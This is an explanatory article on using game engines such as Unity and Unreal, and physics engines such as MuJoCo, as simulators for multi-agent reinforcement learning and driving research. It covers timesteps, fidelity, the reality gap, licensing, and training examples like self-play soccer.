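# Game engines as simulators for multi-agent learning and autonomous-vehicle research

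## Game engines, learning agents and the meaning of fidelity

A game engine is software that runs an interactive 3D world. It draws the scene, computes how bodies move and collide, runs the scripts that govern each object, and takes input from a player. Unity and Unreal Engine are the best-known examples. Game studios use them to build commercial games, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use them, along with some finished games such as Minecraft, to run experiments. In these experiments, a program takes the player's place. Often there are many programs, each controlling its own car, drone or character, and the researcher observes what they learn or how they fail.

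Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018), in *Unity*, use "environment" for the space in which an agent acts and "simulator" for the platform that computes that space. For example, a street junction with traffic is an environment, and the engine that computes the traffic is the simulator. However, Liu and David (2026) point out in *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* that papers frequently call CARLA, a driving simulator, an environment.

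AI researchers used games as test environments long before 3D engines existed. Juliani and colleagues trace this practice from early chess and checkers programs, through a backgammon program of the 1990s, to the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. A neural network called the Deep Q-Network learned to outscore humans on dozens of those games from the screen's pixels alone. Researchers also built 3D platforms on Doom, Quake III and Minecraft.

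### One pass of the engine loop

A game engine runs a loop, and each pass normally produces one picture, or frame. The engine reads the keyboard or controller, runs the scripts attached to objects, advances the physics, detects collisions and renders the scene. The order of these steps varies by engine. Unity runs physics first, then processes input, then runs most of the game's own scripts, according to LogRocket's *Update vs. FixedUpdate vs. LateUpdate in Unity*.

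The physics engine does the moving. It is a component of the game engine, or a separate program that plugs into it (Unity can use Nvidia's PhysX or Havok), and it works in small slices of time. In the simplest scheme, for a slice of length $\Delta t$, it adds up the forces $F$ on a body of mass $m$ and updates first the velocity $v$ and then the position $x$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x \leftarrow x + v\,\Delta t$$

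Then it looks for bodies that touch or overlap and pushes them apart. Unity runs the scripts' collision functions during this physics step, and a researcher would put an instruction such as "the car has crashed, end the run" in those functions.

The outcome depends on $\Delta t$. If each slice lasts as long as the previous frame took, a slow frame makes the next slice long. Fiedler's *Fix Your Timestep!* explains that long slices make simulated springs fly apart and let fast objects pass through walls. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 40 centimetres in a slice of 0.02 seconds. If the computer stalls and the slice grows to half a second, the car jumps 10 metres and can land on the far side of a vehicle crossing its path without the two ever overlapping.

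Fiedler's solution is to keep $\Delta t$ fixed and vary the number of physics steps per frame. The program adds the real time since the last frame to a stored total. While the total is at least $\Delta t$, the program advances the physics by one step and subtracts $\Delta t$ from the total. Any remainder carries over to the next frame. To avoid visible stutter, the program draws each object at a position interpolated between its last two computed positions.

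Unity's physics also uses a fixed step, by default 0.02 seconds, or 50 steps a second, according to Unity's *Set fixed timestep to optimize physics simulation frequency*. Rendering can run at a different rate. In the examples in Unity's *Fixed updates*, a game that draws about 128 frames a second at the default step runs a physics step in every second or third frame, while a game that draws about 40 frames a second with a step of 0.01 seconds runs two or three physics steps in each frame. Epic Games' Unreal starts from a variable frame time and has an option to split long frames into physics sub-steps. If the maximum sub-step is 0.025 seconds, a frame of 0.05 seconds is split into two. In both engines, smaller steps give steadier motion but use more processor time.

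The physics does not depend on rendering, so a researcher whose agents need no camera can switch rendering off and run the simulation faster than real time. Juliani and colleagues, who worked at Unity, put the possible speed-up at up to a hundredfold, depending on the hardware and the complexity of the scene. However, Unity also warns that the physics may behave unpredictably when a user raises the time scale. Comparing the results with a few slower runs is an easy safeguard.

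### Learning by reward, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step an agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a number, the reward, that scores what happened. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a crash or a time limit. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return $G$, the sum of the rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ over the episode, usually with a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1 on later ones:

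$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Unity's *Agents* describes a small practice task in which a cube has to keep a ball balanced on its head. The agent observes eight numbers that give the cube's tilt and the ball's relative position and velocity. Each action turns the cube slightly. The agent earns a small reward for every step the ball stays up. Dropping the ball brings a larger penalty and ends the episode, after which the cube and ball restart from a random position. An agent retrained without the velocity balances noticeably worse, because position alone does not indicate which way the ball is rolling.

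This kind of learning takes a lot of experience, up to billions of samples in some methods, and much of that experience consists of mistakes. Liu and David list safety risks and high cost among the reasons for letting agents make those mistakes in simulation.

Agent-based simulation models a system by giving many individuals rules of behaviour and watching what results. Suppose eight cars are at a junction without traffic lights, two on each of its four arms. A researcher writes the rules by hand: each car stops at the line, gives way to the car on its right, and goes when the crossing is clear. The cars don't learn anything, but the combined effect of their rules is of interest because it can surprise the person who wrote them. If four cars reach the four lines at the same moment, each has a car on its right, so they all wait forever.

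The obvious objection to hand-written rules is that the researcher supplied the behaviour. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) cites the fixed savings rate in economic models as an example of how crude such rules can be, and *ProcureGym* (2026), which models drug procurement, adds that they do not adapt when circumstances change drastically. This hardly matters for some questions, since a traffic engineer who wants to know whether the give-way rule can cause deadlock needs cars that follow it.

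In the learning version, the same eight cars start with no rule about giving way. Each earns 1 point for clearing the junction, loses 10 for a collision and loses a little for every second of waiting, and the cars learn their policies from these rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning means training several agents by reward in one environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. In Unity, switching between the two versions can be a matter of changing settings, since the same agent can run on a hand-written function or a trained network. The labels have also become less distinct. *Eco3S* (2026) describes agent-based modelling as having moved from written rules to reinforcement learning and then to agents that run on large language models, so it is worth checking whether the behaviour in a particular study came from the researcher's rules or from training.

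Having eight learners changes the problem for each of them. Write $s$ for the state of the junction, $a_i$ for the action of car $i$, $a_{-i}$ for the actions of the other seven, and $\pi_j$ for the policy of car $j$. If every car can observe the whole state, the probability of the next state $s'$, from the position of car $i$, is

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

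The physics, $P$, stays the same during training, but the policies $\pi_j$ change with every round, so $P_i$ changes too. Suppose the other cars brake early at first, and car $i$ learns to push in. The others then learn that braking early slows them down and stop doing it, so pushing in now ends in a crash. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it can make the policies cycle instead of settling. *Artificial Utopia* lists the dynamics of systems in which many agents adapt at once among the method's substantial unsolved difficulties.

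The other difficulty is assigning credit to individual cars. If all eight cars share one reward, such as the number of cars that get through the junction in a minute, a car that sat uselessly at the line receives as much as a car that made room for three others. One remedy is to compare the team's reward with what it would have been if car $i$ had taken a default action, such as braking, while the others acted as before. A simulator that can restore a saved state can run that comparison directly, though doing so for every car at every step multiplies the computation required.

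A single controller for all eight cars would avoid both problems, but if each car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, the controller has to choose among $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations of actions at every step. A separate agent for each car chooses among only three actions. Cars at a real junction also have no common controller.

### From engine loop to learning loop

The learning algorithm usually runs outside the engine, in a Python program. Unity's open-source ML-Agents toolkit connects the two, and Unity's guide to the toolkit's Python interface describes the exchange. The Python program first resets the environment. The engine runs until at least one agent needs a decision, then returns the observations and rewards of the waiting agents, with a separate list of those whose episode has just ended. The program uses the policy to choose an action for each waiting agent based on the observations,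 then has the engine advance to the next decision. This cycle repeats while the learning algorithm uses the collected data to improve the policy.

A step in Python therefore differs from a physics step. If the cars at the junction decide ten times a second and the physics runs at 50 steps a second, each decision covers five physics steps, and a car at 14 metres per second travels 1.4 metres before it can react to anything new. When the program sets no action for a group of agents, the engine fills in zeros. If zero means "no throttle", a bug in the researcher's code that leaves actions unset will look like cautious driving.

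*TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division of labour with Unreal. It pairs a simulator of homes and a town with a Python controller that places objects, moves characters and retrieves the state of the scene.

### What "realistic" can mean

People call a simulator realistic for several unrelated reasons. Visual fidelity is how closely simulated camera and sensor data match real data. Physical fidelity is how closely simulated motion, forces and contacts match real ones, such as whether a simulated car takes as long to stop on a wet road as a real one would. Behavioural fidelity is how closely the other drivers, pedestrians or partners in the simulation act like real ones.

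Suppose someone builds a junction in Unreal with wet asphalt, reflections and photographed house fronts, but has the cars follow fixed paths at constant speed. The scene is a decent test for a camera-based pedestrian detector, but it can't test a braking controller because nothing in it brakes. Suppose someone else builds the same junction as eight rectangles on a grey plane, with a careful tyre model and drivers who accept the same gaps in traffic that real drivers accepted in recordings. This version looks crude, but it is far better for studying who yields to whom.

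Evidence for one kind of fidelity does not carry over to the others. In *VirtualEnv*, Swain, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people to rank unlabelled simulation platforms by visual realism, and their own Unreal-based platform came out well ahead. The ranking is evidence of how the scenes look to people. It is only indirect evidence of whether a vision system would respond to the images as it does to real photographs, and it is no evidence about contact forces. Behaviour is probably the hardest of the three to check. Sun and colleagues drive TongSIM's background characters with a mixture of written rules and large language models, which gives the characters a wide range of actions, but only a comparison with real people could show that they behave as people would.

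Besides realism, researchers care about throughput, the number of agent steps that a simulator computes per second of real time. In timings by Juliani and colleagues, one call to a ball-balancing task with 12 agents, each receiving eight numbers, took 5.05 milliseconds. If every agent acts at every call, that is about 2,400 agent steps per second. A food-collecting task with four agents, each receiving a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, took 9.23 milliseconds, or about 430 agent steps per second. The tasks differ in other ways, so the camera images may not account for the whole gap. Detailed physics also takes time. Sun and colleagues observe that fast platforms such as Habitat often simplify contact between objects, while Isaac Sim and OmniGibson simulate it more fully but require much more computation.

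A simulator is repeatable if the same starting state and inputs give the same outcome. Researchers need this to compare two policies, since otherwise the difference between two runs may come from the simulator. A fixed time step helps. Fiedler notes that even a scheme with small leftover time slices loses exact reproducibility through rounding error. Setting the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, also helps. Neither ensures repeatability, however. Unity, for example, does not in general guarantee the order in which it calls the same function on different objects. If each car's script checks whether the crossing is free and then claims it, the car whose script runs first gets through, and two runs from an identical start can diverge at that point.

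### The reality gap

A policy can come to depend on any error in its simulator. The reality gap is the loss of performance when something trained or tested in simulation is used in the real world. Suppose the simulated tyres at the junction have a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.9. A car at a speed $v$ of 10 metres per second can then stop in $v^2/(2\mu g)$, about 5.7 metres, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Waiting lowers the score, so training favours a policy that brakes that late. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, the car needs 12.7 metres and ends up in the middle of the crossing.

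Domain randomization is the usual countermeasure. As Juliani and colleagues describe it, researchers vary textures, lighting, physics and the placement of objects during training so that real conditions fall within the range covered in training. At the junction, they might pick a new friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.0 for each episode, along with the angle of the sun and the positions of parked vans. The policy then has to keep a safety margin or infer the grip from how the car has been responding. A policy that keeps a margin for ice may cross a dry junction too cautiously. Researchers also can vary only what the simulator represents. If every simulated driver gives way correctly, varying the textures and friction will not prepare a car for a driver who waves it through and then pulls out anyway.

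## The case for using a game engine as a research simulator

Researchers can vary friction, sunlight and parked vans between episodes only if the simulator allows it. Many environments that AI researchers relied on in the 2010s did not. An Atari game, for example, runs the way its programmers wrote it. Partly because of this lack of control, Juliani and colleagues recommended game engines as general research simulators in a paper first released in 2018 and revised in 2020. The paper relies mainly on a comparison of features and a survey of projects. It reports training results on Unity's own example tasks, but no experiment that trains the same agents in both a game engine and a rival simulator.

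### The argument and its premises

A new environment exposes weaknesses in current algorithms, but once researchers fix them, it exposes few others. By 2020, learning algorithms had passed human scores on every Atari game in the Arcade Learning Environment. The games can still measure how quickly an algorithm learns, since Juliani and colleagues concede that the best algorithm needed orders of magnitude more training time than a person on many of them. They expect researchers to keep producing good algorithms but are less sure where good environments will come from, because building one takes a lot of time and specialised knowledge.

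The next premise is that progress needs environments with sensory, physical, task-logic and social complexity. At the eight-car junction, the camera's view of wet asphalt and headlights would provide sensory complexity, and the grip of the tyres would provide physical complexity. Giving one car a list of deliveries to plan would add task-logic complexity, and having the cars work out who yields to whom would add social complexity. Juliani and colleagues justify the list partly by pointing out that human intelligence developed in the physical world and in social groups.

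That is a stronger reason to want all four kinds of complexity available somewhere in the field than to want them in one program. The paper's example of task-logic complexity is Go, which served as a test for AI for decades without complex visuals or physics. If different experiments need different kinds of complexity, several specialised simulators could supply them.

A simulator must also be fast and controllable. Speed matters because learning takes a lot of experience, which researchers collect by running many copies of the simulator at once. They also need control over the simulator for domain randomization and for curriculum learning, in which the task starts easy and gets harder as the agent improves.

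The last premise is that modern engines offer all of this: detailed rendering, a choice of physics engines, a scripting language for writing any rules, and support for many characters at once. Juliani and colleagues conclude that engines are the natural next step for AI research.

All eleven authors gave Unity Technologies, which sells the engine they recommend, as their employer. *Introducing Unity Machine Learning Agents Toolkit* (Juliani, 2017), the post that launched Unity's machine-learning toolkit, called serving machine-learning researchers critical to the company's mission. This commercial interest casts little doubt on the feature list, which anyone with a copy of Unity can check. It matters more for the choice of criteria, since criteria drawn from what an engine does well will favour engines. The idea of using engines for research spread slowly outside the company. *Towards VEsNA,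 a Framework for Managing Virtual Environments via Natural Language Agents* (2022) discusses the Unity paper and calls it surprising that so few people had explored engines as platforms for multi-agent systems.

### Four levels of platform

Juliani and colleagues sort simulators by how much a researcher can change.

| Level | What the researcher can choose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single environment | Nothing: one fixed task | Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), one Atari game |
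| Environment suite | A task from a fixed package | Arcade Learning Environment, ProcGen |
| Domain-specific platform | New tasks within one domain, such as locomotion or first-person navigation | MuJoCo, DeepMind Lab, VizDoom, Project Malmo (built on Minecraft) |
| General platform | Visuals, physics, rules and social interactions | Unity with ML-Agents |

Unity is the only example at the top level. The paper allows that Unreal could join it, but says engines lack the interfaces AI research needs until someone adds them. Unity also lacked them before its ML-Agents toolkit.

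In principle, a general platform can produce any environment in the other three levels. A general-purpose programming language can too, so the case for an engine depends on how much work it saves. One project in the paper's survey gives some evidence. Its researchers wanted separately trained body parts to join up and learn to stand or walk together. No standard benchmark let the body and its controller develop together, so they had to create their own environment, and Unity made that practical.

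The paper also presents Obstacle Tower, a Unity environment with a hundred randomly generated floors of puzzles, enemies and obstacles. After 20 million steps of training, baseline algorithms climbed five floors on average. People who had played for five minutes climbed 15, and experts climbed 50. The winner of a six-month public contest reached 19.4. An engine can clearly produce tasks that were hard for the algorithms of 2019. But only one agent learns in the tower, so the results are little evidence about social complexity, which would interest a multi-agent researcher most.

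### Engine features at work in a traffic model

Wang, Kim and colleagues built a traffic model in Unity that uses several of these features (*Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Game Engine*, 2018). They modelled part of Mountain View, California, and studied one car merging from a 267-metre ramp into a string of six on a highway. All seven cars could drive themselves and communicate by radio.

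A Unity object gets its abilities from the components a developer attaches to it. In Wang and colleagues' model, each car has a rigid body, which responds to forces, and colliders, which define its shape and how its wheels touch the road. A script handles communication and speed, and four simulated radars measure distances. This design suits agent-based modelling because a modeller can change one ability without changing the rest of the agent. To let a person drive the ramp car, Wang and colleagues connected a steering wheel and pedals to its control scripts.

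The radio uses the engine's collision detection. A roadside unit sits at the centre of an invisible sphere whose radius is the radio range. The sphere is a trigger: cars pass through it, and Unity calls one function when a car enters and another when it leaves. On entry, the roadside unit's script reads the car's speed, acceleration and position and estimates when the car will reach the merging point. Every few seconds the script sorts the cars by arrival time and tells each one which car to follow, even if that car is still on the other road. Car $k$ then sets its acceleration from its predecessor $p$:

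$$a_k = -\delta\left[(s_k - s_p + h) + \gamma\,(v_k - v_p)\right]$$

Here $s$ is position along the road, increasing in the direction of travel, $v$ is speed, $h$ is the desired spacing, and $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are tuning constants. If two cars travel at the same speed 12 metres apart and the desired spacing is 15 metres, the bracket equals 3 and the rear car brakes. This opens a gap on the highway before the ramp car arrives.

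The spherical trigger models radio contact in a few lines of code, but crudely. Trucks and embankments don't block the signal, and every car inside the sphere is in contact. This is good enough for testing the order in which cars merge, but not for testing how lost messages affect the method.

Wang and colleagues compared the automated merge with 20 runs in which one of four people drove the ramp car. The automated cars took about 31 seconds each to travel 600 metres, compared with 33 when a person drove the ramp car, a reduction of 6.6%. Energy use and carbon dioxide emissions both fell by 7.8%. The 58% cut in pollutant emissions reported in the abstract applies only to carbon monoxide.

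The human drivers had a hard task because the highway cars travelled at 30 metres per second, half a second (about 15 metres) apart, and a difference in height hid them from the ramp for most of the approach. The human-driven car had neither automation nor radio, so the comparison can't separate their benefits. A run with an automated ramp car and no radio would have helped.

They chose Unity mainly because its graphics make the technology easy to demonstrate to the public. They also wanted to connect a driving simulator, reuse other people's components and have good documentation. These practical advantages don't depend on Unity being general in the taxonomy's sense.

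### Crowds, routes and human participants

A crowd model needs to add and remove agents as it runs. Unity's prefabs are templates that a script can copy during the simulation, so it can create a pedestrian at a station exit every two seconds and delete each one at the edge of the map. *A Digital Smart City for Emerging Mobility Systems* (2021) describes a model city that creates its vehicles from prefabs and sets up each one with data from a central computer. In *Simulation for All* (2025), a guide to building traffic studies in Unity, researchers set each agent's starting position, speed and arrival time so that three road users can reach a crossing without signals at the same moment. For example, a cyclist at the guide's standard speed of 15 kilometres per hour has to start 25 metres away to arrive after six seconds.

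Game engines also help agents sense distance and find their way. In a ray cast, the engine follows a straight line from a point and returns the first object it hits. Several ray casts together make a simple distance sensor that takes much less computation than a camera image. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRover*, used a fan of short ray casts to steer a walker through scenes in Unreal. The walker needed no map, but it sometimes wandered into dead ends. *WorldRover* also used a navigation mesh, a map of the walkable surface that the engine computes once and a planner then searches for routes. These routes covered the scenes well and tended to follow efficient paths.

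Efficient movement can be a fault in a crowd model, because people stop, drift and follow each other. The review *Crowd simulation for crisis management* (2020) describes one system that used Unreal for decision-making but Menge, a separate pedestrian simulator, for path finding.

A simulation needs multiplayer networking when several people join from different machines, because it keeps their copies of the world in sync. Software agents on a single machine don't need it. Unity can also export a project to more than 20 kinds of device and to web browsers, so researchers can recruit participants who have never installed an engine.

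Asset stores sell or give away ready-made models and scripts. Wang and colleagues used a system from Unity's store to move their cars along fixed paths, and Swain and colleagues selected objects for their platform from Unreal's. Downloading a model of a chair is harmless, but a traffic script contains its developer's assumptions about how drivers behave, so researchers should read it before reporting how the traffic behaved.

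An agent-based modeller can write the model inside a game engine or keep it in dedicated software and connect the two programs. *ABMU* (Cheliotis, 2021) offers a framework for writing models in Unity. *Coupling Agent-Based Simulations and VR universes* (Drogoul, Taillandier and colleagues, 2025) instead connects Unity to GAMA, an agent-based modelling platform. GAMA simulates the agents, Unity displays them, and people in virtual-reality headsets can intervene.

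Unity can display all or only part of a GAMA simulation. In a model of a flooded town, Unity could show every resident, or only those near the player while GAMA continues to simulate the others. GAMA could also compute just the water level. However, developers must maintain a second program and synchronise data at every step. A direct connection supports only one player, and more players require a third program in between.

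### Where the argument is weakest

"Sophisticated physics" in an engine's feature list can mean physics that looks right. A player will notice a car that sinks into the road, but probably not one that stops two metres late. *Choosing the Right Engine in the Virtual Reality Landscape* (Berrezueta-Guzman and Wagner, 2025) describes the purpose of engine physics as realism or creative freedom, to engage users or meet an application's needs. This doesn't mean an engine's physics is wrong, but a researcher who needs stopping distances has to check them against real ones.

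Game engines also have drawbacks that simpler simulators avoid. Juliani and colleagues acknowledge that Unity uses more memory than an Atari game and adds overhead when researchers run it on many machines. Berrezueta-Guzman and Wagner report that a scene at 4K resolution took 7.2 gigabytes of graphics memory in Unity 2023.2 and 11.5 in Unreal 5.3, and that a cold start took 7.8 seconds in Unity and 12.3 in Unreal. A 24-gigabyte card would therefore hold three copies of the Unity scene or two of the Unreal one. Agents usually see much smaller images, so a training environment should need less memory. Start-up time hardly matters if a copy runs for hours, but it adds up if the engine restarts for every short episode.

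When Xu and colleagues used Unreal to produce about 200 hours of video, a single copy of the engine used only a fraction of a graphics card, because the main limits were the thread that runs the game's logic and the processing of finished frames. They ran several copies on each card and kept them open between jobs to avoid repeating the start-up work. The game-logic thread would probably also limit a large crowd whose scripts all run on it, and a faster graphics card would not remove that limit.

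Game engines lack a research interface, but researchers can add one with some work. Swain and colleagues had to write a Python interface for Unreal, Xu and colleagues controlled it through an existing add-on called SPEAR, and Drogoul and colleagues wrote extensions for both programs they connected. Adding an interface takes less work now than in 2018 because later projects can reuse these tools.

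A game engine's wide range of features is of little benefit to an experiment that doesn't use them. *An Agent-Based Reinforcement Learning Model of Burglary (ARLMB)* trains simulated burglars in Unity with ML-Agents, and they learn where to offend without hand-written rules. The study benefits from the ready-made learning software, but its burglars move over a flat, two-dimensional landscape, so it has little use for 3D rendering or detailed physics. A small purpose-built program could have represented the same town, although its developers would have had to connect the learning algorithm themselves.

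### Unity and Unreal in 2025 and 2026

The two leading engines offer similar features for multi-agent work and differ more in programming languages, access and licensing terms. The licensing terms in this table come mostly from Unity's *Plans & Pricing* and Epic Games' *Licensing*.

| | Unity | Unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | PhysX by default | Chaos, Epic's own physics engine |
| Scripting | C# | C++, or Blueprints, a visual tool |
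| Engine source code | Read-only in the Enterprise plan; adapting it costs extra | Open to all licensees, who may modify it |
| Free use | Students; games and entertainment below $200,000 in revenue or funding | Schools and educators; individuals and businesses below $1 million in revenue |
| Paid use outside games | Industry plan compulsory above $1 million in total finances | $1,850 per seat per year above $1 million in revenue |

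Unity is probably quicker to learn. Berrezueta-Guzman and Wagner estimate that learning enough to build a prototype takes 8 to 12 hours in Unity and 15 to 20 in Unreal, though they rate Unreal higher for realistic images. Unreal's source code is open, so a researcher who suspects that the engine is causing an odd result can read the code and change it. Most Unity users can't see the core of the engine, but they can read the source of PhysX, its physics engine, because Nvidia publishes it. *A Digital Smart City for Emerging Mobility Systems* gives this as one reason for choosing Unity.

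The licences can also limit a study in ways researchers may not expect. Epic Games' *Unreal® Engine End User License Agreement* exempts educational and non-commercial work from seat fees, but it treats any use on behalf of a company as commercial. It forbids combining the engine with code under the GPL, a common open-source licence, and allows engine source code to be shared only with other licensees, apart from snippets of up to 30 lines. It also forbids using the engine's code or bundled content as training input for generative AI.

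Epic also forbids using MetaHumans, its realistic digital people, to train or test AI systems. For rendered images of MetaHumans, the ban covers AI systems "crafted to replicate the functionality of MetaHuman". A laboratory that wants to use such characters to train or test a pedestrian detector should therefore ask a lawyer first.

Unity's free Personal plan covers only games and entertainment, so a start-up that simulates traffic can't use it, however small its revenue. In May 2025, the Industry plan cost at least $4,950 a year, according to Unity's *Choose the plan that is right for you*.

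Epic Games and Unity can each change their terms while a project is under way. Epic announced the seat fee for companies outside games in *We are updating Unreal Engine, Twinmotion, and RealityCapture pricing in late April* (2024). Unity planned to charge for installations of finished games, then exempted its Personal plan and gave larger customers the option of paying 2.5% of revenue (Palumbo, *Unity to Cap Runtime Fee to 2.5% of Revenue Over $1M*). It later abandoned the fee (BTW Media, *unity must rebuild pricing power without taxing developer trust*).

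Such a fee would barely have affected a university laboratory, which has few installations to charge for. Unity (2025) announced a change that could affect research more directly. From version 6.3, paid plans no longer include the Havok physics engine. A group that built its vehicles on Havok has to stay on an older version, make other arrangements, or switch physics engines and recheck its results.

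### Dedicated physics engines

MuJoCo is a physics engine that researchers use mainly to study how robots and simulated bodies move. Juliani and colleagues praised its physics but criticized its limited rendering. They also objected that it compiled each model before running it, which made it awkward to create and destroy objects during a simulation. It would have been poorly suited to simulating a crowd with people entering and leaving.

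MuJoCo has changed a great deal since then. Google DeepMind bought it in 2021 and released the source code in 2022. Researchers can now edit a model in code, and its 2025 documentation includes examples that generate terrain this way. MuJoCo must compile an edited model before running it, so part of the second objection still applies. Its *Changelog* records work in 2026 on attaching one model to another and on changing parameters after compilation, which helps with domain randomization.

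The first objection is also weaker now. MuJoCo Warp, officially released in February 2026, is a version of MuJoCo that runs very many simulations in parallel on Nvidia graphics processors. Nvidia and Google DeepMind maintain it jointly, according to the MuJoCo release announcement. Another release soon afterwards added batch rendering, which produces images for many simulations together, according to the MuJoCo release notes. This makes it more practical to train agents that need cameras, though it doesn't supply the furnished streets and animated pedestrians available in an asset store.

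The changelog also shows how much attention physical accuracy takes. In April 2026 the developers added a method that conserves the energy of a freely spinning body. In May they restricted it, because bodies gained energy when they touched something or moved through a fluid. In July they replaced it with a method that prevents the gain but slightly damps tumbling. A player would never notice these differences, but a robot's controller might learn to exploit the extra energy. The February release also included a toolbox for system identification (estimating a simulator's physical parameters from recordings of real motion).

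Open-source software also requires upkeep. In 2026, MuJoCo's developers changed the default handling of contacts and redefined two contact settings, so an old model can behave differently in a new version. In late 2025 they ended support for an earlier rendering add-on, according to the MuJoCo release notes. Unlike with a commercial engine, however, a laboratory can keep the old source code and continue using it without permission.

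Researchers can also combine the two kinds of engine. Plugins let Unity use the MuJoCo or Bullet physics engine in place of PhysX. OpenAI used Unity's rendering in a project that transferred a robotic hand's policy from a simulator to a physical hand. A camera-guided hand needs both convincing images and accurate contact forces, so connecting two programs can be worth the extra work. Doing so would have added little to the ramp study, in which the cars followed preset paths and the result depended on their speeds.

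## Training several agents together in Unity and Unreal

The cars in the ramp study followed rules their designers wrote. For several cars to learn instead, a researcher has to decide what each one observes and which ones share a policy. In Unity's ML-Agents Toolkit, both are settings on each car.

### Agents, sensors and shared policies

An agent in ML-Agents is a component that a researcher attaches to a body in the scene, such as a car or a soccer player. Its sensors collect observations. A camera sensor supplies an image, and a ray sensor supplies distances to nearby objects. For anything else, such as the car's own speed, the researcher writes a function that adds values to the observation one at a time. Unity's *Learning Environment Design Agents* lists the types this function accepts, including whole numbers, true-or-false values, positions and rotations. Unity stores a 3D position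 as three numbers and a 3D rotation as four, so a car's position and rotation take up seven places in the observation.

A single object called the Academy coordinates all the agents in a simulation. It resets the scene, has the agents collect observations when a decision is due, exchanges data with the Python program and then lets the simulation advance.

Each agent also has a behaviour name, and all agents with the same name share one policy. If the eight cars at the junction all have the name "driver", one network learns from the experience of all eight. The cars can still act differently, because each one feeds its own observations into the network. But two cars that observe the same thing have the same probability of taking each action, so one can go first only by chance. A lorry that needs more room to brake could have a different behaviour name and learn its own policy.

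Unity's *ML Agents Overview* separates the training phase, in which the policy changes, from the inference phase, in which characters use the finished policy. During inference, the engine can run the network without Python. For training, Unity supplies two general-purpose algorithms, as well as MA-POCA for cooperative agents, self-play for opponents, and two methods that imitate recorded demonstrations. Most of the experiments below use one of the general-purpose algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Researchers can also use their own algorithms, since the toolkit can present a scene through Gym or PettingZoo, common Python interfaces for single-agent and multi-agent environments.

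### A training run in two-against-two soccer

The toolkit's soccer task, SoccerTwos, puts two teams of two on a small pitch. Each player senses its surroundings with 14 rays, 11 spread over 120 degrees in front and three over 90 degrees behind. Each ray returns eight numbers. Six indicate what kind of object it hit (the ball, a wall, either goal, a teammate or an opponent), one indicates that it hit nothing, and one gives the distance. To capture movement, the observation also includes the two previous readings, for a total of 14 × 8 × 3 = 336 numbers.

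At each decision, a player can move forwards or backwards, move left or right, and turn left or right. Each choice also includes doing nothing, so there are 27 combinations. The team that scores gets 1 minus the fraction of the time limit that has passed, and the team that concedes gets −1. A goal halfway through is therefore worth 0.5 to the scorers, and the falling reward encourages them to attack early. There is no separate reward for passing or defending.

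Agents in competitive games need opponents of about their own skill level. A beginner learns little from an expert who always wins, as Hugging Face's *Self-Play* illustrates with a child new to soccer, and not much more from a very weak opponent. In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Unity's *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents* reports that reliable training in the soccer task took a lot of reward engineering before version 0.14 of the toolkit added self-play.

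At the start of a run, all four players have the same untrained network and move more or less at random. One team learns while the other uses a fixed, saved copy of the network. The training program regularly adds a new copy to a pool of past opponents. If it saves one every 50,000 steps, keeps the latest ten, and plays half the games against the current network, the other half are against versions up to 500,000 steps old. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* explains that a larger pool contains more varied behaviour and that longer gaps between copies give a wider range of skill.

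Saved copies reduce the non-stationarity that affected the cars at the junction, because a frozen opponent stays the same while the learner adapts to it. Old copies also keep exposing the learner to tactics that its current opponents no longer use.

Both soccer teams have the same bodies, observations and rewards, so one policy can play for either. Unity's *Training with Self-Play* contrasts this with a game of strikers against a goalkeeper, where a shared policy may not be ideal.

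Average reward is a poor guide to progress here, because it hardly moves if both teams improve equally. The toolkit therefore calculates an Elo rating, a measure that comes from chess. If the current policy has rating $R_A$ and its opponent $R_B$, the policy's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After a game with result $S_A$ (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), a policy's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $E_A$ is its expected score and $K$ sets the size of the change. With $K = 16$, the winner of a game between two policies rated 1,200 gains 8 points. A policy rated 1,300 should score 0.64 on average against one rated 1,200, so it gains only 5.8 points for a win and drops 10.2 for a loss. A rising rating means the policy is beating its predecessors. Ratings from separate runs are not comparable because each run has its own pool of opponents.

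### Crediting an agent that has left the scene

Soccer players all stay on the pitch until the episode ends, but in other group tasks an agent may drop out early, for example when a robot's battery runs flat or a game character dies so that the others can get through a door. PPO learns from the rewards an agent receives up to its own last step, so it cannot credit the agent for the group's later success. Cohen, Teng and colleagues at Unity called this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and developed MA-POCA to solve it.

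Their Dungeon Escape task poses this problem. Five agents are in a room with a locked door and a green dragon that holds the key. An agent that runs into the green dragon kills it, but both disappear. Another agent must then pick up the key and reach the door while two pink dragons try to eat the nearest agent. The whole team gets a reward of 1 if any agent escapes, and fails if the green dragon reaches a portal first.

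Earlier methods put a removed agent into an absorbing state, a fixed placeholder observation that it kept until the episode ended, whatever action it chose. The agent therefore still received the team's reward, and existing algorithms needed no changes. However, the network that evaluates the team needs inputs for the largest number of agents that could ever be present. If more than half of them have been removed, most of the data that the system stores and transmits describes inactive agents.

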